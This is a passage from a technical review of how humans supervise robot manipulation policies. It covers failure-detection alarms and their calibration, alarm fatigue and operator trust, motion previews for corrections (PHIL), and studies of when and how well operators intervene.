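If ReAP gave a warning only when both parts agreed, it would raise six false alarms instead of 21, but it would also miss 21 more failures.

Liu and colleagues also estimated how early the alarms came, using another AI model to label the moment when each failure began. For the failures that ReAP caught, the alarm came before that moment by an average of 8.1% of the run with OpenVLA and 4.5% with π₀. Failed runs lasted 535 steps, so the alarms came about 43 and 24 steps early, which would give the operator 2.2 and 1.2 seconds at the carrot set-up's 20 steps a second. Someone who needs 1.3 seconds to respond would be in time with OpenVLA and slightly late with π₀. The operator may have more time in practice, because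 damage doesn't always happen as soon as a failure begins. But these are averages, so some individual alarms may have come too late.

An early alarm can be uninformative, because any alarm during a run that later fails counts as a correct detection. Diff-DAgger, another monitor in the same comparison, caught 99% of π₀'s failures and gave earlier warnings than ReAP. But its balanced accuracy was 53%, which implies that it also flagged about 93% of successful runs.

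Accurate alarms can also come too late to be useful. When Liu and colleagues trained SAFE with a single label for each whole run, its balanced accuracy with OpenVLA was 80%, but the alarm came on average 93% of the way through a failed run, counting missed failures as 100%. With the rising label, the alarm came earlier, at 64%, but balanced accuracy fell to 69%.

### Setting the threshold

Developers commonly set the threshold with conformal calibration, which uses only successful runs. In the simplest version, they use the policy to collect successful runs that the monitor wasn't trained on, record the monitor's highest score in each run, and set the threshold above most of these scores.

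Suppose they have 50 good runs and want at most 10% false alarms. They sort the 50 peak scores from lowest to highest and use the 46th as the threshold. The peak of a new good run is equally likely to fall into any of the 51 places before, between or after the 50 existing scores. Five of those places lie above the 46th score, so the chance of a false alarm is 5/51, or 9.8%. In general, for *n* good runs and an allowed false-alarm rate α, the threshold is the score at position

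⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up.

Guaranteeing a low false-alarm rate requires enough calibration runs. With ten runs, even setting the alarm threshold at the highest score only guarantees a rate of at most 1/11, or 9%. Agia calibrated the chair-pushing monitor on ten runs and aimed for 5%, but guaranteeing 5% requires at least 19 runs.

Scores may also rise during difficult moments in a good run, such as grasping. *SAFE* and Liu and colleagues therefore use a threshold that changes over time:

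threshold(*t*) = μ(*t*) + *q* · *m*(*t*).

Here μ(*t*) is the average score of good runs at time *t*, and *m*(*t*) describes how much those scores vary. To choose a single value of *q*, the developers find the largest deviation in each good run, relative to *m*(*t*), and rank the runs by it.

Liu and colleagues use the largest deviation because a run needs to cross the threshold only once to cause a false alarm. If they set a separate threshold at each of 20 moments, each of which 10% of good runs would cross, and the scores were independent, 88% of good runs would cross at least one. Real scores are correlated over time, so the effect is smaller. But when they tried separate thresholds with OpenVLA, the detector's balanced accuracy fell from 74% to 62%, although its alarms came earlier.

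The guarantee limits false alarms but not missed failures, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would satisfy it. It applies only if new good runs are statistically like the calibration runs, which may stop being true if the lighting changes. *SAFE* calibrates on familiar tasks and tests on new ones, where this condition may not hold. The limit also applies to each run separately. At 10% per run, an operator who watches ten good runs has a 65% chance of at least one false alarm.

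If either of two monitors can raise the alarm, the combined false-alarm rate can be as high as the sum of their separate rates. Liu and colleagues set a 15% limit for each of ReAP's two monitors, so the combined limit would be 30%, but the approximation they used guarantees neither limit. The actual combined rate was 28% with OpenVLA and 3% with π₀, so a team would need to measure it for its own policy and tasks.

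### When most runs succeed

According to *SAFE*, a score above the threshold indicates failure "with nominal confidence 1−α". The chance that an alarm is real depends on how often the policy fails, so setting α at 10% does not mean that an alarm has a 90% chance of being real, although the phrase is easy to misread that way.

Suppose a policy fails in 50 of 1,000 runs. The monitor catches 90% of failures and falsely flags 10% of good runs, so it raises 45 true alarms and 95 false ones. Only 32% of the alarms are real. If *p* is the share of runs that fail, *d* the share of failures caught and *f* the share of good runs flagged, the share of alarms that are real is

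*pd* / [*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*].

The same monitor looks much better or worse with other policies:

| Runs that fail | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|
| 50% | 90% |
| 5% | 32% |
| 1% | 8% |

Improving the policy therefore makes each alarm less likely to be real, unless the monitor improves too. Tests often don't show this problem because so many of their runs are failures. Agia used ten good and ten failed runs for the chair task, and *SAFE* used 30 of each for every real-robot task. If ReAP kept its measured detection and false-alarm rates but only 5% of runs failed, about 57% of its alarms would be real with π₀ and 13% with OpenVLA.

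Reducing false alarms helps more than catching the last few failures. In the example with 1,000 runs, catching all 50 failures would raise the share of alarms that are real from 32% to only 34%. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 10% to 1% instead would raise it to 83%.

### Ignoring alarms

People tend to respond to alarms about as often as the alarms are right. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability*, gave participants a demanding task with alarms that were real 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About nine in ten participants roughly matched their response rate to the share of real alarms. In the example, an operator who did this would respond to a random third of the alarms and catch about 14 of the 50 failures instead of 45.

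Ignoring alarms can be rational. The operator in the example has to check about three alarms to find one real failure, so checking is worthwhile if missing a failure is worse than making about three checks. This is clearly true if the gripper might break something, but less clear if it might only drop a carrot.

The human-factors researcher Joachim Meyer separates two ways of depending on an alarm. Compliance means acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance means assuming that all is well when it doesn't. In *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) tested whether false alarms weaken only compliance and misses weaken only reliance. Thirty-two students did a tracking task while monitoring a system with an imperfect alarm. Misses seemed to affect only reliance, but false alarms weakened both and hurt overall performance more than misses did. A developer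 who accepts many false alarms to avoid a few misses may therefore have an operator who ignores the alarm and also spends more effort checking when it is silent.

The effect of false alarms is weaker in some workplaces. In *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) analysed 495 alerts about possible collisions between aircraft, 45% of which were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but there was no evidence that they ignored real ones or reacted to them more slowly. Controllers often changed an aircraft's course before the alert appeared.

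In a children's hospital, by contrast, nurses responded more slowly when, in the previous two hours, the same patient had set off many alarms that required no action. This gradual loss of response is known as alarm fatigue. Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015) filmed 36 nurses there for 210 hours and found that 99% of alarms about patients' condition on the ordinary ward, and 87% in intensive care, required no action. The study was observational, so something else about those patients may have contributed to the slower responses. The researchers timed responses when no clinician was in the room, whereas air traffic controllers were already watching the aircraft. That may explain why the results differ, and a robot supervisor could be in either position.

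A general rule about accuracy is also hard to apply to rare failures. *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (Wickens and Dixon, 2007) reviewed 20 studies and concluded that an aid that is right less than about 70% of the time is worse than no aid. The monitor in the example is well above that threshold, since it is right in 900 of 1,000 runs, yet two-thirds of its alarms are false.

### Trusting silence

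The monitor in the example gives no warning in 860 runs, and five of these fail. An operator who assumes that runs without a warning will succeed, and stops watching them, would almost always be right but would miss all five failures. If that operator could have spotted 47 of the 50 failures without help, relying entirely on the monitor would reduce that to 45 at most.

*Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) tested how well people catch such misses. Participants did a tracking task and managed fuel while an automated system monitored the engine gauges. They noticed about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when it alternated between high and low. The low detection rate did not occur when watching the gauges was their only task. Someone who watches one robot may therefore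 stay alert more easily than someone who watches several or has other work to do.

More recent work suggests that very reliable systems are still hard to supervise. In *Near-Perfect Automation* (2023), Foroughi, Devlin and colleagues asked 73 people to monitor three automated search feeds for 40 minutes. The system made two mistakes, a miss and a false alarm. Only 34% of participants identified the miss, while 67% identified the false alarm. Participants who failed to notice the mistakes trusted the system more afterwards.

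An operator can miss a failure without being complacent. Moray and Inagaki (2000) argue in *Attention and Complacency* that a person with several things to watch should look less often at the most reliable one. Even someone who follows the best possible schedule will miss some failures. To show that operators trust a monitor too much, an experimenter would have to record where they look and compare that with a sensible schedule. Telling operators to pay more attention won't help if they already divide it well.

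### Checking an alarm against the robot

The main experiments on SAFE, Sentinel, ReAP and Hide-and-Seek did not have an operator respond to alarms. For SAFE, people marked when a failure happened or needed intervention, but only as a reference for the timing of the alarms. In the real-robot tests of ReAP, Liu and colleagues recorded the alarms and let the robot continue.

Supervisors may ignore fewer alarms if they can check whether the alarms are real. *Decision-Making and Response Strategies in Interaction with Alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports four experiments with 256 participants. When at most half of the alarms were real and participants couldn't check them, most participants ignored many of them. They ignored far fewer when they could check, even if checking took effort, although having other work to do at the same time affected how they responded.

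A robot supervisor can often check a warning by looking at the gripper, but this works less well for the earliest warnings. ReAP's predictor can raise an alarm while the scene still looks normal. Of the 62 failures that ReAP caught with OpenVLA, 17 triggered only the predictor. An operator who sees the gripper moving normally towards its target may think the alarm is false. After a few such alarms, the operator may start to distrust early warnings, which leave the most time to act.

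The interface could show which part raised the alarm, or give a stronger warning when both did. *Likelihood Alarm Displays* (Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz, 1988) found that warnings graded by likelihood can help people divide their attention between tasks. In the OpenVLA test, 41 of the 47 alarms raised by both parts were real, compared with 21 of the 36 raised by only one. If only 5% of runs failed, these shares would fall to about 26% and 7%. An alarm from both parts would then be almost four times as likely to be real as an alarm from one, but it would still usually be false.

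## Does previewing a policy's next motion help the operator correct it?

A preview can help the operator produce better training data, but nobody has shown that it helps them notice more mistakes. In the main experiment on real robots, policies retrained on corrections made with a preview succeeded more often than policies retrained on ordinary corrections. Most of that advantage disappeared when the researchers used a standard training method on the corrections made with a preview.

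A preview leaves more of the judgement to the operator than an alarm does, and it shows them where the gripper is about to go. The operator can see that the path leads to the pot while the carrot is still on the table.

### Taking over and handing back

Jiang and colleagues' system, PHIL (Proactive Human-in-the-Loop), uses a Meta Quest 3 headset to show the gripper's predicted path as two coloured trails and to draw a virtual copy of the arm over the real one. The headset uses a printed code to align the graphics with the room. If the alignment is no better than in Carriero and colleagues' headset system, the trails could be 14 mm off at half a metre from the robot's base, which might make a good grasp look like a miss.

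The trails keep updating while the operator steers, so the operator can check what the policy would do next before letting go of the trigger. Without the preview, the operator would have to hand back control to find out.

Jiang and colleagues call correction with the preview proactive because the operator can act before the error happens. They call correction reactive when the operator watches the arm without a headset and takes over once an error occurs or looks likely. The two differ in degree, since an attentive operator can often see without graphics that the gripper is heading the wrong way.

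### Learning from the motions the operator rejected

Jiang and colleagues compare PHIL mainly with HG-DAgger, which Kelly and colleagues developed and tested on simulated and real driving. *MoE-DAgger* (2026) lists HG-DAgger among several methods that reduce how much supervision a policy needs. The human decides when to intervene in HG-DAgger, whereas in many of the other methods software triggers a request for help when, for example, several models disagree or the scene looks unfamiliar. The version in the PHIL experiments trains the policy to imitate the operator's corrections as well as the original demonstrations, without using what the policy had been about to do.

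PHIL also learns from the motions the arm didn't carry out. Suppose the operator takes over just as a new chunk appears and holds the trigger for two seconds. The headset shows four chunks in that time. The last one counts as accepted, because the operator let go after seeing it, and the other three count as rejected. PHIL pairs each rejected chunk with the 1.5 seconds of motion the arm made from the same position. For the third chunk, those 1.5 seconds include half a second after the release, when the policy was back in control.

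The training uses the policy's imitation loss, which measures how poorly the policy reproduces a given motion. The loss should be lower for the correction than for the rejected motion. For each pair, the penalty is

−log σ(β[ℓ(rejected) − ℓ(corrected)]),

where ℓ is the imitation loss, σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), and β sets how sharply the penalty responds to the difference. With β = 1, the penalty is 0.69 if the two losses are equal. It falls to 0.13 if the loss for the rejected motion is 2 higher, and rises to 2.13 if it is 2 lower.

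Because the penalty depends only on the difference, training could reduce it by making the rejected motion less likely without making the correction more likely. PHIL also keeps training on the original demonstrations, which should limit this problem.

### How much time the preview gives

Each preview shows 1.5 seconds of motion, but while the policy is in control, the arm carries out only the first half second as drawn. The policy may revise the remaining second.

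How long the operator has to react therefore depends on how consistent the policy is. If successive chunks agree, the preview shows a wrong motion 1 to 1.5 seconds before the arm makes it, depending on where the motion falls between updates. If the wrong motion appears only in the newest chunk, in the part the arm is about to carry out, the operator has less than half a second. Computing and drawing the chunk shortens both times.

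People can stop a robot in less than half a second if they know what to watch for. Helander, Karwan and Etherton (1987), in *A Model of Human Reaction Time to Dangerous Robot Arm Movements*, had nine men hit a large button whenever a robot arm moving back and forth went past its usual turning point. They took about 0.4 seconds when the arm moved at 15 cm a second and 0.25 seconds at 45 cm a second, probably because the faster overrun was easier to see.

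People react more slowly when they are surprised. Helander and colleagues describe a 1984 Japanese experiment in which participants pressed a pendant key to raise a robot arm, but it moved towards them instead. They took 0.53 seconds on average to press the stop button, but a response two standard deviations slower would take 1.42 seconds.

An operator whose finger is already on PHIL's trigger doesn't have to reach for a button, which saves most of the hand movement in a reaction. In Collins (1989), *Experimental Evaluation of Emergency Stop Buttons on Hand-Held Teach Pendants*, twelve men released a touch pad when they saw a robot arm move erratically and then reached for the emergency stop. The reach alone took between 0.11 and 0.17 seconds on average, depending on the button's size and position.

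But these participants were reacting to an arm that was visibly moving wrongly. An operator using PHIL has to work out what a drawn path will lead to, which probably takes longer. If a wrong motion appears only in the newest chunk, even an operator who responds in the average 0.53 seconds would do so after the motion had started. If successive chunks agree, the same operator would have roughly 0.5 to 1 second left to decide whether the path is wrong. Someone who needs 1.3 seconds in total would respond in time to about 40% of such errors, if the errors are spread evenly between updates.

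A late correction often does little harm. If the gripper sets off for the pot without the carrot, the operator can take over a moment later, as they would have done without a preview. A delay matters much more when the gripper is about to hit the rim. Engineers could make more of the preview reliable if the policy replaced its chunks less often, but the arm would then respond more slowly when somebody nudges the carrot.

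The later part of the preview can also cause unnecessary takeovers. If the policy is about to switch to passing the pot on the other side, the operator may take over because of a path the arm would not have followed. Jiang and colleagues do not report how often the arm followed the last second of a preview.

### Success rates after retraining

The experiments used four tasks: picking up a banana, folding a towel, cooking a carrot, and putting a lemon in a drawer. For each task, Jiang and colleagues first trained a base policy on demonstrations, using three to nine for the banana and ten to thirty for the others. An operator then corrected the policy during five runs with the preview and five without it. The researchers retrained the policy on these corrections and tested each version in 25 runs.

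They did this with a diffusion policy, which produces a motion by starting from random noise and removing it step by step, and with X-VLA, a pretrained vision-language-action model.

| Average success | Diffusion policy | X-VLA |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 30.0% | 31.6% |
| HG-DAgger, without preview | 44.0% | 57.8% |
| PHIL, with preview | 70.3% | 76.9% |

The gains are large for only five runs of correction, but Jiang and colleagues also tested a stronger alternative than HG-DAgger with the diffusion policy. This method learns what to add to the base policy's motion, and it averaged 51% using the same corrections as HG-DAgger.

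PHIL's advantage also varied between tasks. With X-VLA, it came mostly from the towel and lemon tasks. On the carrot task, PHIL and HG-DAgger had equal success rates with ten and thirty demonstrations, and PHIL was ahead only with twenty (68% against 48%).

These comparisons change two things at once. PHIL had previewed corrections and a training method that uses rejected motions, and HG-DAgger had neither.

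### Is it the preview or the training?

To separate the two, Jiang and colleagues trained the diffusion policy on both kinds of correction with both methods, using the smallest number of demonstrations for each task. They also tried a mixture of two runs with the preview and three without.

| Training method | Corrections | Banana | Towel | Carrot | Lemon | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
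| None (base policy) | None | 36% | 24% | 4% | 0% | 16% |
| Imitation | Without preview | 56% | 48% | 24% | 20% | 37% |
| Imitation | With preview | 56% | 40% | 28% | 36% | 40% |
| Imitation | Mixed | 60% | 52% | 36% | 60% | 52% |
| Preference | Without preview | 48% | 36% | 24% | 16% | 31% |
| Preference | With preview | 56% | 68% | 52% | 40% | 54% |
| Preference | Mixed | 16% | 20% | 0% | 12% | 12% |

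Under plain imitation, previewed corrections gave no consistent gain. Success was higher on the carrot and lemon tasks, lower on the towel task and the same on the banana task. Under preference training, previewed corrections improved success on all four tasks. Preference training without the preview was, if anything, worse than imitation. The preview and preference training together raised average success from 37% to 54%, though neither helped much alone.

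Results for single tasks are uncertain because each figure comes from only 25 runs. Pooling the four tasks gives 100 runs per row. In the pooled results, the preview adds 23 percentage points under the preference method, with a 95% interval of about 10 to 36. Under imitation it adds 3 points, with an interval of −10 to 17. The true uncertainty is larger, because each task had only one set of five runs for each kind of correction, and another five might have produced a better or worse policy.

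The preview may help preference training by making the labels more accurate. An operator who corrected the arm without a headset never saw the policy's predictions, but the training still counted them as rejected, even though some were probably fine. An operator who sees a prediction and keeps holding the trigger has at least had a chance to judge it. Imitation doesn't use the rejected motions, so mislabeling them can't harm it, which would explain why the preview made so little difference there.

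If this explanation is right, the preview helped more by recording what the operator disapproved of than by warning the operator earlier. Jiang and colleagues could test this by hiding the preview until the operator takes over. The operator would then get no early warning but still see the predictions that become training data.

Imitation did best with the mixed corrections, finishing only two points behind PHIL on average and well ahead of it on the lemon task. But under the preference method, the same corrections produced policies that did worse than the base policy on three of the four tasks. Jiang and colleagues report this drop but don't explain it.

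This could be a problem in practice, because an operator with a preview will sometimes react too late and correct an error that has already happened, so the data from a normal working day would also be mixed. That mixture might be less harmful than the one in the experiment, since the operator would have seen the predictions. Still, a team planning to use PHIL should test this first. Until someone does, imitation on mixed corrections looks like the safer choice.

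### Policies that recover from nothing

One clear benefit of previewed corrections, regardless of the training method, was that policies made fewer unnecessary recovery movements. Policies trained on ordinary corrections often made these movements when nothing had gone wrong, such as backing away from a carrot they could have grasped and approaching it again. This is probably because an operator who takes over after an error has to undo it first, and the policy learns to copy the undoing too.

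Jiang and colleagues trained policies with HG-DAgger and counted the unnecessary recoveries in successful runs. They found 214 in 120 runs after training on ordinary corrections, and 21 in 120 after training on corrections made with a preview. The difference appeared in every task and with every number of demonstrations tested. Someone has to judge whether each movement was necessary, so the count could be biased if that person knew which policy was running. But bias alone is unlikely to explain a tenfold difference.

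Fewer such movements should also make a policy easier to supervise. An operator who sees the gripper back away from the carrot has to work out whether something went wrong, and may take over unnecessarily. But recovery movements are useful when a grasp fails. The count covered only successful runs, so it doesn't show whether policies trained on previewed corrections became worse at recovering from real errors.

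### The operator's side of the experiment

Jiang and colleagues do not state how many people operated the robot. If it was one person or a few team members, they probably knew the policies and the display well. A newcomer might read the trails more slowly, or take over whenever a trail looked odd.

The researchers also didn't measure the operators' workload or count their missed errors or unnecessary takeovers. The success rates are for the retrained policy running without corrections, so they reflect the quality of the corrections only indirectly. An operator could have missed half of the errors in the preview and still collected enough good corrections to improve the policy.

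The preview saved the operator little steering overall. The researchers report what share of the training data came from corrections, which indicates how long the operator steered because the demonstrations were the same with and without the preview. Averaged over the four tasks and all numbers of demonstrations, corrections made up about 20% of the data without the preview and 19% with it. On the carrot task with ten demonstrations, the share fell from 33% to 26%, but elsewhere the two shares were usually close. The preview may have made watching easier, as the researchers argue, or harder, since graphics can draw attention away from everything else on the table.

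Operators wore the headset only when they had the preview, so the comparison also includes any effect of the headset itself, such as a narrower view of the arm.

### Previews in a driving simulator

PHIL builds on a method from *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) that showed previews on a flat screen. Five students supervised a simulated car while it learned to drive through heavy traffic. Dots showed where the car would be over the next second, in green if the path was safe and red if it led to a collision. The display was therefore also a warning, and the students may have responded to the colour more than to the path.

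The preview was less faithful than PHIL's. This policy chose one action at a time, so there was no chunk to draw. Instead, the software calculated where the car would go if it repeated its current action for ten steps. But the policy could choose a different action at the next step, and the car would then leave the drawn path.

The training also made the stronger assumption that when a student steered away from a collision, the same steering was correct at several predicted positions further along the path. This is reasonable for a few steps but less so further ahead. Success was highest when the software extended each correction over four steps, and fell when it extended corrections much further. PHIL avoids this assumption by comparing two motions from a position the arm actually reached.

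After 10,000 steps of training, the car completed 76% of its test drives, compared with 46% for the best of the other methods. The students drove for 29% of the training steps, compared with 32% to 69% under the other methods. Cai and colleagues conclude that the preview significantly reduces the burden on the supervisor, but they did not measure workload, so the students may have driven less without finding the car easier to supervise.

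Their other experiments also suggest that the training method matters more than the display. They replaced the students with a neural network that took over whenever the predicted path contained a crash, left the road or was too slow. Every training method therefore had a supervisor that read the preview without mistakes. The success rate was 42% with imitation alone, 81% with both imitation and preference training, and only 4% with preference training alone. The 4% result fits the worry that a policy can learn what to avoid without learning what to do.

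### Correcting the robot after the run

A preview leaves the operator about a second to decide. *VR-DAgger* (Zurbrügg, Portela and colleagues, 2026) removes this time pressure by letting a simulated robot fail first. Software then measures how uncertain the policy was at each moment by computing ten predictions with parts of the network randomly switched off and checking how much they disagree. The operator watches two-second clips of the three most uncertain moments, picks the one that most needs correcting, and takes over from there in virtual reality.

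The researchers compared using the clips with having the operator watch each failed run in full. On tasks with a pan, a drawer and a valve, collecting a correction took about 11 seconds with the clips and 19 with full viewing, a saving of over 40%. After two rounds of corrections, the policies succeeded in 80% of runs on average with the clips and 81% with full viewing, although full viewing did somewhat better on the harder versions of the drawer and valve tasks.

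The three clips show the moments when the policy was most uncertain, so they can miss a mistake it made when it was confident. If it heads confidently for the pot with an empty gripper, the clips may all come from other parts of the run, leaving the operator to choose among clips that don't show the mistake.

Zurbrügg and colleagues' method also needs a simulator that can return to the chosen moment. On a real table, someone would have to put the carrot, the pot and the arm back where they were. Because the software selects clips only from runs that have already failed, the operator never has to notice a failure as it happens or stop the arm before it does damage.

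## When do operators intervene, and are their interventions right?

Operators tend to intervene when the robot has stopped making progress, and their corrections are better than the robot's own actions only somewhat more often than not. The most direct evidence comes from *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026), which recorded eight people supervising a simulated arm while it learned three tasks. Depending on the participant, the human's action was better than the robot's in 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, compared with the 50% expected from choosing between the two actions at random.

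Those figures depend heavily on what "better" means, and on how people reached the point of correcting the robot at all.

### From noticing to handing back

An operator who corrects a robot while it runs has to detect a problem, decide whether to step in, take control, make the correction and hand control back. The control device affects every step.

The control device affects what operators can detect because it determines where they are. In *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2020), people supervised a simulated robot from home with a phone and a web browser. They saw only flat video, whereas someone holding a pendant or the robot's own arm stands next to the real objects. The device can also give feedback by touch. In *Affective Shared Autonomy* (2026), operators steered a remote robot by moving a pair of mechanical arms, and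 could feel through the handles when the automatic assistance stepped in. However, these operators were already driving the robot, so their hands were on the handles.

The phone also makes the decision less hurried. It has one button that pauses the policy and another that the operator holds down to take over, so an operator who suspects a problem can pause the policy before deciding whether to take over. With a hand controller that has only a takeover trigger, the operator can gain time by squeezing the trigger and keeping still, but has to keep squeezing.

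When the operator takes control, the phone, like PHIL, follows only relative movement, which avoids a sudden jump. For a two-armed robot, Teegavarapu and colleagues used a second pair of arms that copied the robot's movements while the policy controlled it, so the operator could take hold of them at any moment without making the robot jump.

The devices differ most in how the operator makes a correction. Pushing the real arm is natural, but it puts the operator's hand beside the pot and perhaps in the camera images that the policy learns from. A pendant is made for stopping the robot and positioning it carefully. Its keys would be slow for a correction that has to lower the gripper, shift it sideways and turn it at the same time. None of the takeover systems described here uses a pendant.

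Operators usually hand control back to the policy by letting go of the controls. In *Real-Time Operator Takeover for Visuomotor Diffusion Policy Training* (Moletta, Welle and colleagues, 2025), the operator squeezes a trigger on a virtual-reality controller to override the policy. Releasing the trigger restarts the policy instead of stopping the arm, as with PHIL's trigger.

### Sharing control instead of switching it

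Control doesn't have to switch completely. Smith, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *BlenDAgger*, mixed the two commands during a correction, so that the arm carried out

(1 − α) × human command + α × policy command.

A fixed half-and-half mix of the policy's and operator's commands would work poorly near an obstacle. If the policy steers the arm towards the rim of the pot and the operator pushes back equally hard, the commands cancel and the arm stays where it is. The software therefore lowers α, the policy's share of the mix, when the two commands disagree, when the scene differs from the policy's training data, or when the operator pushes harder.

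In a simulated coffee-making task, the arm took a median of 0.20 seconds to follow the operator's command closely under this scheme, compared with 0.15 seconds when the operator simply took over and 1.15 seconds with the fixed mix. An arm moving at 25 cm a second can travel 29 cm in 1.15 seconds.

Blending made the changes of control 57% smoother, as measured by the size of the jump in the command when a correction started or ended. The 14 novices who tried it on a real arm apparently didn't feel the difference. Their ratings of smoothness were about four times as likely if the two methods felt the same as if they felt different. But they finished the tasks faster with blending and spent less time correcting. Smith and colleagues also hoped that seeing the policy's actions during a correction would help people judge when to start and stop, but the evidence on timing was inconclusive.

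### Operators react to a lack of progress

Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, proposed a formula for the decision to step in. The operator compares the action they would take with the one they expect from the robot, and intervenes if the advantage is worth the effort:

P(intervene) = Φ(*Q*ₕ − *Q*ᵣ − *c*).

*Q*ₕ is the value of the operator's own action, *Q*ᵣ is the average value of the actions they expect from the robot, and *c* is the effort of intervening. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the result into a probability and gives 50% when the result is zero. If *Q*ₕ exceeds *Q*ᵣ by 1.5 and the effort is 1, the chance of an intervention is Φ(0.5), or 69%. If a clumsier device raises the effort to 3, the chance falls to 7%.

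Without a preview, operators can't see the robot's next action before it happens, so the formula uses the action they expect. An operator who overestimates the policy will therefore intervene too rarely, no matter how well they can see.

Ten people tested the model by supervising a real arm that had to fit an octagonal block through a hole. They used a game controller and were in control 30–40% of the time. The model predicted when they would intervene better than a neural network trained on their earlier interventions, and better than always guessing "no intervention". But its predictions are based only on the present moment, and Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that real people may wait, for instance to let the robot fail in a way it can recover from.

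The recordings by Teegavarapu and colleagues suggest that people take the recent past into account. Their eight participants, all familiar with controlling robots remotely, watched two camera views and took over with a SpaceMouse, a desktop knob that senses pushes in every direction. The policy kept learning as they watched. Each participant supervised all three tasks. The recordings cover about 2,000 attempts and 200,000 time steps, of which about 40,000 were under human control.

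To analyse the recordings, the researchers trained a separate policy until it did the tasks well, along with a network that estimates the value of any situation. The reward comes only at success and shrinks by a factor γ with every step it takes to get there, so a situation *d* steps from success has the value

*V* = γᵈ.

If γ is 0.99, a situation 50 steps from success has a value of 0.61, and one 20 steps away has 0.82. A rising value means the robot is getting closer to success.

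The robot's individual actions were about as good just before a takeover as at other times, but for every participant, the value had levelled off or fallen over the steps before the takeover.

The result has two other possible explanations. An operator who spots a bad motion at once but needs a second to react will also take over after the value has dropped, so slow reactions could be mistaken for patience. The paper also describes the participants as intervening when they judged that the robot was failing or making too little progress. If they had been told to do this, the result partly reflects that instruction.

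A stall is also a weak predictor of exactly when an operator will intervene. The researchers built a rule that predicts an intervention whenever recent progress falls below a threshold, and tested it on held-out recordings. It identified 61% of the moments of intervention, but only 17.5% of the moments it flagged were interventions. A rule based on how bad the robot's current action was did worse, at 45% and 11%. The researchers didn't test MILE's formula, which might do better if the operator's expectations of the robot fell during a stall.

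Mandlekar and colleagues built their training method on a related idea. They expect people to step in where a task demands precision, such as inserting a pod into a coffee machine, and to hand back control once the robot is past the difficulty. Robots often stall during steps that need this precision.

An operator who waits for the robot to stall before intervening will notice when the gripper hovers over the stove. Waiting works less well when the gripper is about to hit the rim of the pot, because the arm may move quickly until contact. The operator may also miss that the gripper is empty on its way to the pot, because the movement can look like progress.

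### What "better" means in the recordings

Teegavarapu and colleagues compared the human's action with the robot's by having the trained network estimate the value of each, assuming the arm took that action from the same position and then behaved as well as possible. They counted the action with the higher estimate as better. They did not carry out the robot's rejected action to see where it led.

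The comparison is therefore only as reliable as the network. If a person grasps an object from the left but the reference policy learned to grasp it from the right, the network may undervalue a good approach. The researchers found such mismatches between people's corrections and the policies that training produced. The network may also be least accurate where people intervene most, because a policy that does the task well rarely reaches those situations.

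A second measure expresses the cost of an action as a ratio:

(steps to success after this action) / (steps to success after the best action).

Corrections scored 3.16 on average, and the actions in ordinary human demonstrations scored 1.91, where a perfect action would score 1. The score is a ratio that depends on how close the robot is to finishing, so an average of 3.16 doesn't mean that corrections made the task take three times as long. If a wrong move adds two steps, the score is 52/50, or 1.04, when success is 50 steps away, and 3/1, or 3, when it is one step away. A few clumsy movements near the end could account for much of the average.

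The most informative measure is a score for each whole takeover: the number of steps by which the robot got closer to success, divided by the number of steps the human was in control. If the robot was 40 steps from success when the operator took over and 30 steps away when they let go 20 steps later, the score is 10/20, or 0.5. A near-perfect operator would score 1. In 83% of takeovers the score was below 1, and in 30% it was negative, meaning that the operator left the robot further from success than they found it. Backing out of a jam doesn't explain the negative scores, because the shortest route from a jam already includes backing out. Errors in the network's estimates might explain some of them.

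The device may also have contributed. Participants could move the gripper in three directions and open or close it, but could not turn it, because the researchers had removed rotation to make the controls easier.

Corrections can still be worth collecting, because they come from situations the policy handles badly. Moletta and colleagues compared policies trained on 60 full demonstrations with others trained on 20 demonstrations and 40 takeovers. The software also saved the moments just before each takeover, so the data showed how the trouble began.

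| Task | 60 demonstrations | 20 demonstrations and 40 takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| Pen in box, camera on the arm | 60% | 90% |
| Pen in box, camera on the scene | 70% | 100% |
| Folding trousers, camera on the arm | 70% | 82.5% |
| Folding trousers, camera on the scene | 70% | 80% |
| Rice moved in 45 seconds | 41 g | 49 g |

Each figure comes from ten trials, so no single row is strong evidence. But takeovers did better in every row, and also in all five comparisons with 40 recordings in total. They also took less operator time. The rice recordings totaled 466 seconds with takeovers and 869 without.

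Teegavarapu and colleagues reasonably conclude from their analysis that training should treat a correction as a hint about where to explore, not as the right answer. Their method gives the policy a small bonus for the human's actions but lets it find better ones. On a real arm, its success rates were 10–50% higher than those of other methods.

### Experienced operators wait longer

Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, compared 11 novices, 11 people with intermediate experience and five experienced operators at CSIRO, Australia's national research agency, and Monash University. Participants watched a simulated tracked robot explore four tunnels. Each person could intervene once per tunnel by placing a waypoint for the robot to drive to. The robot used mapping and planning software from a robotics competition, not a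 learned policy, and the researchers had recorded its runs in advance so that everybody saw the same behaviour.

Novices stepped in significantly earlier than intermediate and experienced participants, who usually waited until the robot had met an obstacle, which gave it a chance to free itself. Experienced participants also placed their waypoints more consistently and pointed the robot away from the trouble. In one tunnel, novices and intermediate participants sent it into a narrow passage.

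These are moderate effects. After allowing for differences between the tunnels, expertise explained about 10% of the variation in timing and 7% in waypoint position. The evidence is also weaker than it looks from the *p*-values (0.006 for timing and 0.04 for position). The analysis treated the 108 interventions as independent, although each person made four of them, and the experienced group had only five members.

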